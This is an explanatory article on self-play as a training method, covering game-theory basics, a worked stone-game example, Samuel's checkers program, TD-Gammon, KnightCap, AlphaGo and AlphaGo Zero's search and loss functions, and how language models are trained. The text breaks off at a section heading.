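# Self-play as a training method, from board games to language models

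## What self-play is and why it can teach

Self-play trains a computer program by having it practise against copies of itself. Programmers first used it for board games, beginning with checkers in the 1950s, and in the 2010s it produced Go and chess programs stronger than any human player. Researchers have since applied it to simulated robots, poker, video games and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In work on language models, another version of the learner often writes the exercises instead of playing the opponent, so a current definition has to cover tasks as well as opponents and partners.

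Self-play is attractive because nobody has to supply a teacher. It is less obvious how a program with no knowledge can learn from an opponent that has none either.

### Agents, rewards and values

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a single number called the reward. In chess, the state is the position on the board and the action is a move. The reward is zero until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. If the agent wins after forty moves, the reward doesn't show which of them won the game, so the agent has to learn that over many games.

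The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. The value of a position is the expected future reward when play continues under a given policy, so it depends on how both sides will play. For example, a winning endgame is worth +1 to a player who knows how to finish it and less to one who does not.

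A simple way to learn values is to keep an estimate for each position and shift it a little after every game:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, a small fraction such as 0.1. The agent also has to try moves that don't look best, because it learns nothing about a move it never makes. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, Plaat (2020) gives a common compromise, which is to play the best-looking move 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

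### Games with two sides

An opponent who is also learning makes the environment change under the agent's feet. The vocabulary for that case comes from game theory.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Chess and Go are zero-sum, but many contests that look similar are not. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated wrestlers with a reward of +1,000 for winning and −1,000 for losing. Both wrestlers received −1,000 for a draw, so their rewards did not always sum to zero.

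A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. It may do badly against other opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The first player's expected reward is u₁(a, b) when the first player uses strategy a and the second uses b. The pair (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every alternative a and the matching condition holds for the second player.

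In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same result, called the value of the game, and a player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy averages at least that much against any opponent. A program that reaches equilibrium by playing copies of itself will therefore also average at least that much against opponents it has never played. This guarantee does not extend to games where the players have interests in common or games with three or more players.

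A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond the value of the game. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy. Calculating it exactly requires a true best response, which nobody can compute for a game the size of Go.

Researchers therefore often report Elo ratings, a system from competitive chess that turns match results into one number per player. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

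E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A's expected score, E, is 0.5 when the ratings are equal and about 0.91 when A leads by 400 points. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, rated a self-playing program this way with K = 32 for newcomers, so a newcomer that beat an equally rated opponent gained 16 points. They also note that if a program has played only its own predecessors, its rating is relative to that pool and can't be compared with ratings from elsewhere.

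### The training loop

In each round of self-play, a program plays games against a copy of itself, and the rules determine the score of each finished game. A learning algorithm uses those games to update the program's policy and value estimates. The updated program then becomes the opponent in the next round.

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, followed these steps in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that starts from random settings and plays both sides of every game. Each game ends with a score of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to bring its predicted score for each position closer to the final score, and to give higher probabilities to the moves that a look-ahead search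 preferred. The updated network plays the next games.

Designers differ most over how to replace the opponent. AlphaZero always used its latest network. AlphaGo Zero, its Go-only predecessor, generated games with the best network so far and replaced it only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it. Bansal and colleagues drew opponents at random from older versions, because when they used the newest version, one of their two agents tended to pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Older opponents also help in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because a program that trains only against its latest self can keep repeating the same sequence of strategies.

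### A pile of stones

A small game can illustrate the self-play loop. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The learner is given only these rules. At first, it and a copy of itself both play at random.

With two stones left, taking both wins at once, while taking one hands the last stone to the copy. A few games settle that.

Three stones are harder. If the learner takes two, the copy must take the last stone and wins. If the learner takes one, two stones remain. Half the time the random copy takes both and wins; otherwise it takes one, and the learner wins by taking the last. The learner therefore estimates that it has an even chance of winning from three stones.

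In the next round both sides have improved, and the copy now takes both stones whenever two are left. The table gives the share of games that each first move wins. In the middle column both sides play at random after that move. In the right-hand column both sides choose the moves that did best in the middle column.

| Stones left and first move | Wins against the random copy | Wins against the improved copy |
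|---|---|---|
| Two, take one | 0 | 0 |
| Two, take both | 1 | 1 |
| Three, take one | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three, take two | 0 | 0 |
| Four, take one | 3/4 | 1 |
| Four, take two | 1/2 | 0 |

Taking one from three now loses every time. Both moves from three lose, so three is a lost position for whoever has to move. That makes four a certain win, because the player to move can take one and leave the copy with three.

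Repeated defeats gradually replace the learner's old estimate for three stones. That estimate starts at 0, which means an even chance of winning on the scale from −1 to +1. With α at 0.1 in the update rule, the first defeat lowers it to −0.1 and the second to −0.19. After twenty defeats in a row, it is about −0.88.

The first lesson was correct against a random player, because taking one stone from three is the best response to such a player and wins half the time. If the copy had kept playing randomly, the estimate would have stayed at an even chance however many games the two played. The estimate changed because the copy learned to play a smaller pile better. Corrections of this kind spread backwards from the end of the game. Six stones is also a losing position for the learner, because either move leaves four or five, and from both of those the copy can leave the learner with three. Every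 multiple of three is lost for the player to move, and two players who leave a multiple of three whenever they can are in a Nash equilibrium.

Exploitability is also easy to compute here. From four stones the player to move should win, so the game's value to the other player is −1. Suppose a random player moves first against an opponent who plays the best response. If the random player takes two, the opponent takes the remaining two and wins. If the random player takes one, the opponent faces three stones, takes one, and wins half the time. The opponent wins three games in four, for an average reward of +0.5. The random player's exploitability from that position is the difference between +0.5 and −1, which is 1.5.

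The stone game makes self-play look easier than it often is, because the program needs only one estimate per pile, whereas a neural network has to judge positions it has never seen. Self-play's corrections help only if the network can learn from them. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a related game in which players take any number of counters from one of several heaps. A person can work out who is winning any Nim position with a short calculation. With five heaps, the program's value network told won positions from lost ones with 90% accuracy. With seven heaps, and 645,120 possible positions, its accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to the winning rule, which depends on whether certain counts are odd or even. Neural networks find such rules hard to learn from examples, especially when early games between weak players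 have mislabelled many positions.

### What the method supplies and what it assumes

Self-play supplies an opponent of matched strength. A beginner that plays only grandmasters learns almost nothing about which moves are better, because it loses whatever it tries. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half its games at every stage. Its opponent gets stronger as it improves, which Bansal and colleagues call a natural curriculum. Plaat credits this easy-to-hard ordering for AlphaGo Zero's training time of days, compared with weeks or months for AlphaGo, an earlier program that began by studying human games. The ordering probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because AlphaGo Zero also replaced AlphaGo's three networks with one.

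The wrestling experiments did not always keep the environment at the right difficulty, although *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's post about them, says that self-play "always" does. Runaway opponents were one problem. Another was that two simulated bodies that cannot yet stand will almost never win a contest by accident, and without wins they have nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues had to add a separate reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and they phased it out over the first 10 to 15% of training.

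Self-play also supplies as much data as the computers can generate. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. AlphaGo's collection of expert human games held 28 million positions. The rules determine who won each game, so no one has to judge the play to score it.

These benefits rest on three assumptions, and board games satisfy all of them so completely that they are easy to overlook.

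- The rules are known. The program must be able to list its legal moves and work out what follows from each. AlphaZero used this knowledge to play its games and again to look ahead before every move.
- The simulator is cheap. Even for board games the cost is considerable: Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer generation, to train the networks on them. A physical robot or a conversation with a person cannot run at anything like that rate.
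- The score is trustworthy. Reinforcement learning raises whatever number it receives, so the number has to measure what the designers want. In chess it does by definition. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, Bansal and colleagues gave a successful goalkeeper 500 extra points for touching the ball and 500 more for still standing at the end, because the defending then looked more realistic. Their own judgement had become part of the score.

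### Neighbouring methods

In symmetric self-play, both sides have the same moves and the same aim, so one policy can play either side. In asymmetric self-play, the two sides have different jobs. Bansal and colleagues, for example, trained a separate policy for each role in a game where one agent blocks and the other tries to get past. The asymmetric form that matters most for language models pairs a proposer, which writes training tasks, with a solver, which attempts them. Some systems train only the solver, which *Search Self-play* (2025) treats as a weakness because a proposer that does not learn cannot develop along with the solver.

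In imitation, by contrast, the learner trains to predict an expert's moves from a record of the expert's play. This needs no simulator and no score, and it gets a beginner to a decent level quickly, which is how AlphaGo started. But the record is finite, and the learner can't tell from it when the expert was wrong.

Training a model on its own filtered outputs is closer to self-play, and people often confuse the two. The model attempts a set of problems many times, a filter keeps the successful attempts, and the model trains on those. The model generates its own data, but the problems do not change as it improves. In the stone game, this would mean playing against a copy that always moves at random and studying the wins. Half the games that began with the model taking one stone from three would pass the filter, and because the copy never improves, no later game would show that three stones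 is a losing position.

### How language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the network is the policy.

A language model first learns to predict text, as training adjusts it at each point in an enormous amount of text to make the token that came next more likely. This gives it grammar, facts and considerable reasoning skill, but does not make it answer questions. It may well continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

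Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers that people or other models have written. The model learns to imitate these answers, so this training has the limits of imitation.

Preference labels come next. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model records which is better. Comparing two answers takes less time and skill than writing a good one, so labels are cheaper than demonstrations. A labeller can also choose an answer better than any they could have written. Developers commonly use the labels to train a preference model, which predicts which of two answers a labeller would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. When the labels come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).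 For mathematics and code, developers can instead compute a reward by checking the answer or running the program.

A preference label thus determines who won, as the rules do in Go, but less well. People have to supply the labels, they disagree with one another, and a preference model trained on a limited number of labels can reward style instead of quality. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested judging models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Two purpose-built preference models picked the better answer 47% and 43% of the time, and both reached 65% when given a written list of criteria. Yu and colleagues chose the cases because they were misleading, so the error rates are not typical. Such errors still matter in training, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever its judge overrates.

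Yu and colleagues found that published studies of self-play with language models concentrated on tasks with checkable answers. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) likewise describes a field focused mainly on code and mathematics, where automatic checkers give reliable rewards. Self-play can readily provide the prompt and the two answers to compare. To replace human preference labels, it would also need a trustworthy way to choose between answers that no program can check, such as two versions of a condolence letter.

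## Checkers, backgammon and chess before deep learning (1950s to 1990s)

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a computer playing checkers in 1952 and learning from its games by 1955. Self-play had its first great success almost forty years later, when a backgammon program came close to the best human players. Attempts to repeat that success in chess, Go and Othello fell short, and by the late 1990s researchers disagreed about whether the backgammon program had succeeded because of its learning method or because of the game itself.

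### Samuel's checkers program

The program Samuel described in 1959 chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves, and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. This procedure is called minimax search, and Plaat recalls that generations of game programmers grew up with it.

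The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number that describes the position, such as how freely a side can move, and each w is a weight that the program could change. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved uninformative. He set the piece-advantage term himself and kept it fixed, because with the wrong sign on that term the program would learn to give its pieces away.

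Samuel first had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta, and kept Beta's weights fixed during each game. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move by comparing the score it had given its previous position with the score its look-ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to the others. When Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. When Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck with poor weights. AlphaGo Zero later used a similar rule, replacing the network that generated its self-play games only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it.

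Alpha corrected itself using its own scores rather than the results of games. A program trained this way can make its successive scores agree perfectly without playing any better, by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel noticed this problem and relied on the fixed piece-advantage term to prevent it.

In the first test, Alpha won 16 games against Beta and lost 12. Amateurs who played the program partway through the test found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel then made the learning steadier, and in the first 28 games of a new series Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. These scores are weak evidence of strength because Beta was an earlier version of Alpha. After 28 games, the program still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

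Arthur Samuel's checkers program soon had a better reputation than its play justified. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. In the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer points out that Nealey first won the state title in 1966 and lost the 1962 game through an elementary mistake. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

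By then Samuel was relying more on published games between experts. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes an improved method for this "book learning", which adjusted the program to prefer the moves masters had played. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that the original weight-adjusting procedure had soon reached a plateau and that book games had greatly sped it up. Players below master strength still found weaknesses in the later program and steered it into positions it played very badly.

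### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, called a blot, sends it back to the far end of the board. Players can also occupy points to block the opponent's path. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. If the opponent has taken none off, the win is called a gammon and counts double.

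Searching ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, or some 400 continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A program therefore has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, first trained a neural network called Neurogammon on expert games, and it won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a successor that learned by playing itself. In the early experiments, its inputs recorded only where the checkers stood. Pollack and Blair (1998) copied this encoding in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, using four inputs per player for each of the 24 points. Another two per player counted the checkers off the board or waiting to re-enter it, for a total of 196.

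These inputs fed a layer of up to 40 hidden units. The network had four outputs, one for a normal win and one for a gammon by each side, which together gave an expected score for the position. To choose a move, the program evaluated every position it could reach with the current roll and picked the best. The same network chose moves for both sides.

The update rule in the stone game moved each estimate towards the final result. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formalized in the 1980s, moves it towards the next estimate instead, much as Samuel's Alpha did. For each output Y, TD-Gammon changed its weights w after every move by this formula:

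w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇Y_k

Here Y_t is the estimate at move t, and α is again the learning rate. The gradient ∇Y_k measures how much the estimate at move k would change if each weight rose slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the difference between Y_{t+1} and Y_t corrects earlier estimates. At λ = 0 the update corrects only the latest estimate, Y_t, and at λ = 1 it also corrects all the earlier ones in full. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}, which ties the estimates to who won and closes the loophole in Samuel's method.

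For example, suppose one output is the probability that White wins, and follow a single weight. The network estimates 0.50 at the second position and, after a good roll, 0.60 at the third. The gradient for this weight was 0.2 at the first position and 0.4 at the second. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.7, the change is

0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50) × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.0054

The higher weight raises the second position's estimate by about 0.002 and the first position's by about 0.001. Training makes a change like this to thousands of weights after every move. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver report in *TDLeaf(lambda)* that backgammon programmers commonly set λ near 0.7 and find that its exact value matters little.

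Because the network's starting weights were random, early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit blots, avoid leaving its own and occupy useful points. It took tens of thousands of games to learn subtler ideas. After 200,000 games, the best network with raw-board inputs played as well as Neurogammon, although it had not been trained on any expert games.

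### Results against experts

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, such as the strength of a blockade, to the inputs. All the versions that played against leading humans had these features, so their results do not show what self-play achieves without human knowledge. These versions also trained for longer. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* reports that a network with 80 hidden units stopped improving after about 1.5 million games.

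| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 added a shallow search as well as more training, so self-play does not account for all of the improvement. A few dozen games are also a small sample in a game with so much luck. But the experts' analysis of individual moves supports the same conclusion. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought its judgement of complicated positions was better than any human's, though its endgame technique was weaker.

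TD-Gammon also changed how people opened the game. With a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had for thirty years used the 1 to "slot", moving a lone checker to the valuable 5 point and hoping the opponent would miss it. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to "split" the two checkers at the far end of the board by moving one of them. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices thousands of times with different dice, and splitting did better. This was not independent evidence, because TD-Gammon itself had played the games, but a few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

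The network played this well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the gap between many good and bad moves. Tesauro explains that the positions a player can reach on one turn look very similar, so the network's estimates for them are all off by about the same amount and still rank them correctly.

### Why backgammon suited self-play

Tesauro thought the dice helped in several ways. They take a program into positions it would not have chosen. Without them, two copies can repeat a narrow range of games and settle on a poor strategy that works only against itself, as self-playing programs had already done in checkers and Go. Backgammon games also always end, even between random players, because pieces move backwards only when hit. In a game without dice, random players might play forever and never receive a result to learn from.

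Dice also make the value function smooth, which makes it easier for a neural network to learn. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, whereas moving one chess piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. Even a weighted sum of the raw inputs, which is roughly what the network learned first, plays better than a typical human beginner. Tesauro expected a weighted sum to do much worse in chess or Go, where a piece's worth depends more on the pieces around it.

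Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University tested whether temporal-difference learning was necessary. They started with a network that had 20 hidden units and all 3,980 weights set to zero. In each round they created a challenger by making small random changes to the current champion's weights, then had the two play four games. Each pair of games used the same dice rolls with the order of play reversed. If the challenger won at least three games, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. They required more wins in later rounds. This method, called hill-climbing, does not involve working out which moves were good.

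After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. The best version reached 45%. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to self-play and to the nature of backgammon. They pointed out that the lead often changes. While the two sides' checkers can still hit each other, a player's chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so nearly every move has consequences to learn from. Backgammon also has no draws, whereas in chess two copies of a program can keep drawing without exposing each other's weaknesses, and then stop improving.

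They also tested how much the matched opponent contributed by training new networks against fixed champions from rounds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the first run. Learning began fast and then levelled off against the weakest champion, and began very slowly against the strongest. A network whose opponent improved along with it outperformed all the networks trained against fixed champions.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, disputed the claim about temporal-difference learning. He tested his 1992 networks, which had no hand-designed features, against Pubeval. The network with 20 hidden units won 56% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60%. The gap between 56% and Pollack and Blair's 40 to 45% corresponds to about 400 to 550 points in the rating system for human tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and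 a world-class one.

Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and won at most 41% of games against Pubeval. The weights stayed so small that the network effectively computed a weighted sum, like Samuel's program. Such a sum can penalize every blot, but it cannot represent a point that is valuable early in the game and a liability near the end. Tesauro offered this only as a working hypothesis. If it is right, self-play and the dice were enough to teach even a crude learner the simple part of backgammon, but learning the rest required a better algorithm.

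### KnightCap

A chess program usually has to search several moves ahead to see whether a piece is about to be captured. In the late 1990s, *KnightCap*, by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, adapted temporal-difference learning to this kind of search. A minimax score is the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line the search finds, so their method, TDLeaf(λ), applies the update to that position instead of the one on the board.

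KnightCap scored positions with a weighted sum of their features. It started with sensible values for the pieces and every other weight at zero, and trained by playing people and other programs on a public internet chess server. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, a decent club player's level, to 2150, which is master level. Baxter and his colleagues then trained a second copy from the same starting point through 600 games of self-play. In a 100-game match against the version trained online, the self-play copy scored 11%, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points.

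Baxter and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. KnightCap always chose the same move in the same position, so many of its self-play games were nearly identical, and they were unlike the games that people of its strength play. Strong opponents online could force it into positions that it misjudged, which were the ones it most needed to learn from. People on the server preferred opponents near their own rating, so KnightCap faced stronger players as it improved. Online play thus kept the main attraction of self-play, an opponent of similar strength, and added variety.

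The result is weaker evidence against self-play than the score suggests. KnightCap played only 600 games against itself, compared with TD-Gammon's hundreds of thousands, and its self-play included no random moves. Baxter and colleagues mention that Beal and Smith had just used self-play with some random moves to learn sensible values for the chess pieces within 2,000 games. KnightCap's progress also depended on its starting weights. When it began with every weight equal to the value of a pawn, it gained only about 300 points in more than 1,000 online games.

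### What researchers believed around 2000

Most researchers at the end of the 1990s regarded TD-Gammon as an exception. Pollack and Blair wrote that self-taught programs usually develop "eccentric and brittle strategies" that fail against experts. They could name only one other self-play project of similar complexity, Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures that evolved by competing. Baxter and colleagues described a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated the backgammon result in Othello, Go or chess.

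Pollack and Blair cite a proof that suitable self-play leads to optimal play in zero-sum games. But the proofs that temporal-difference learning arrives at good estimates covered only evaluation functions that were weighted sums, and only when the learner's moves did not depend on the weights it was learning. TD-Gammon met neither condition, so nobody could predict whether its method would work in another game.

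To make up for the lack of dice in games like chess, Tesauro suggested starting from random positions or choosing some moves at random. Such noise had already proved important in experiments with Go and Othello. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 using minimax search on very fast hardware, and Plaat recalls that until 2013 most people in the field thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games. AlphaZero later learned chess entirely from self-play. In backgammon, several programmers had reproduced TD-Gammon's success by 2002, according to that year's *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets*, which also reported that at least two other neural-network programs appeared to play better than any human.

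## AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2016 to 2020)

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest Go players. It had started by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and became much stronger. In December 2017 AlphaZero brought the same method to chess, where self-play had given disappointing results twenty years earlier. Unlike TD-Gammon, which had chosen its moves with little or no look-ahead, the DeepMind programs searched ahead from every position, and from AlphaGo Zero onwards the search also supplied the targets for training.

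In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80. Chess programs could search several moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula, but nobody had found a good formula for Go.

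### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programmers found a way round this problem in 2006. To score a position, a program can play it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and average the results, much as Robertie had TD-Gammon play out backgammon openings. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also uses those results to decide where to look next. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeating four steps:

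1. Selection: follow moves already in the tree, preferring those with good average results and those with few visits.
2. Expansion: on reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position to it.
3. Evaluation: estimate the value of the new position, originally by playing it out.
4. Backup: update the average result and the visit count of every move on the path.

After thousands of these simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits, because a few lucky results can distort an average more easily than a visit count. Plaat recalls that MCTS looked strange to programmers who had learned minimax, because it deliberately leaves most moves unexplored, while minimax tries every move in case a harmless-looking one hides an attack. With unlimited simulations, MCTS's estimates approach the values under perfect play, but Go programs stalled for years at the level of strong amateurs.

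### AlphaGo's training

AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network to this search. A policy network identified plausible moves, and a value network evaluated positions without playing the game out. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained them in three stages, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

The policy network first learned to imitate human moves from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server. It predicted up to 57% of the human moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. A second, much simpler policy predicted only 24%, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, which made it fast enough for playouts.

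In the second stage, a copy of the policy network improved through self-play. Its opponents came at random from a pool of its own earlier versions, and the pool gained a new member every 500 rounds. The variety kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its current self. After each game, training adjusted the network's weights for every move:

change in weights ∝ z × ∇ log p(a | s)

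Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, and z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if they lost. A win therefore makes all the winner's moves more likely, including the bad ones. Over 1.28 million games these errors tend to cancel, because good moves turn up more often in wins. After one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate human moves. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

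The third stage trained the value network to predict who would win. Silver and colleagues first used positions from complete human games. Successive positions differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorized the results of games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. The researchers then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The imitating network played the opening of each game, the program made one random move, and the self-play network finished the game. With this data, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

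During a match, the search scored each new position by combining the value network's estimate v with the result z of one fast playout:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

AlphaGo played best when it weighted the value network and playouts equally, with λ at 0.5. On one machine, its Elo rating was 2,890 with both, 2,416 with playouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone.

The search took its move suggestions from the network trained to imitate human players, although the network trained by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that the reason is that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Self-play therefore contributed to the finished program mainly through the value network.

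### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of their five faster informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count toward the match result. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

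Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, losing only the fourth game. Plaat writes that experts had expected programs to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level. The best-known move of the match was move 37 of the second game, which surprised the commentators. David Silver, who led the project, told *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo's search rated the move highly, though imitation of human play alone would almost never have produced it.

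DeepMind had changed the training between the two matches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the newer value network learned from games in which the whole program, including its search, played itself. They repeated this several times, using each improved network to play stronger games for the next round of training. AlphaGo Zero used the same cycle.

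### AlphaGo Zero's algorithm

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, has a single network with two outputs. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points and a pass) and a value v between −1 and +1. Its weights are initially random.

The program searches before every move in every self-play game. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score:

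score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and N is the number of times it has tried the move. P is the prior, the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated the position. The total is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The bonus is larger for moves with a higher prior, and it shrinks as N grows.

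Suppose a position has two moves and c is 1.

| Move | Average value Q | Prior P | Visits N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 × √15 / 11 ≈ 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 × √15 / 6 ≈ 0.26 | 0.81 |

The search tries the second move, which has both the better average and the larger bonus. If the new position it reaches is worth only 0.10, the second move's average falls to (5 × 0.55 + 0.10) / 6, or about 0.48. Its score drops to 0.70 and the first move's rises slightly to 0.72, so the next simulation tries the first move.

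AlphaGo Zero makes no playouts. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and its value updates the averages along the path. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly π favours the most visited move. If two moves have 10 and 5 visits, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random according to π, with τ at 1, so that games differ. After that it plays the most visited move.

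Each position in a finished game becomes a training example with two targets. The network's move probabilities p should match the search probabilities π, and its value v should match the result z, which is +1 if the side to move went on to win and −1 if it lost. Training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + 0.0001 × ‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large weights θ. If the network gave v = 0.3 in a game the player won, the first term is 0.49. With p at 0.6 and 0.4 and π at 0.67 and 0.33, the second is about 0.646, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.637 if p matched π exactly. Such small corrections add up over millions of positions.

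The program could still overlook a good move forever if the network gave it almost no probability. To prevent this, self-play mixes random noise into the priors for the move it is about to make:

P = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

Here η is a new set of probabilities drawn for each search from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. With this parameter, most of the noise falls on a few moves, so each search explores a few unlikely moves in earnest. If those moves are bad, their average values fall and the search stops choosing them.

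### Why the search is a good teacher

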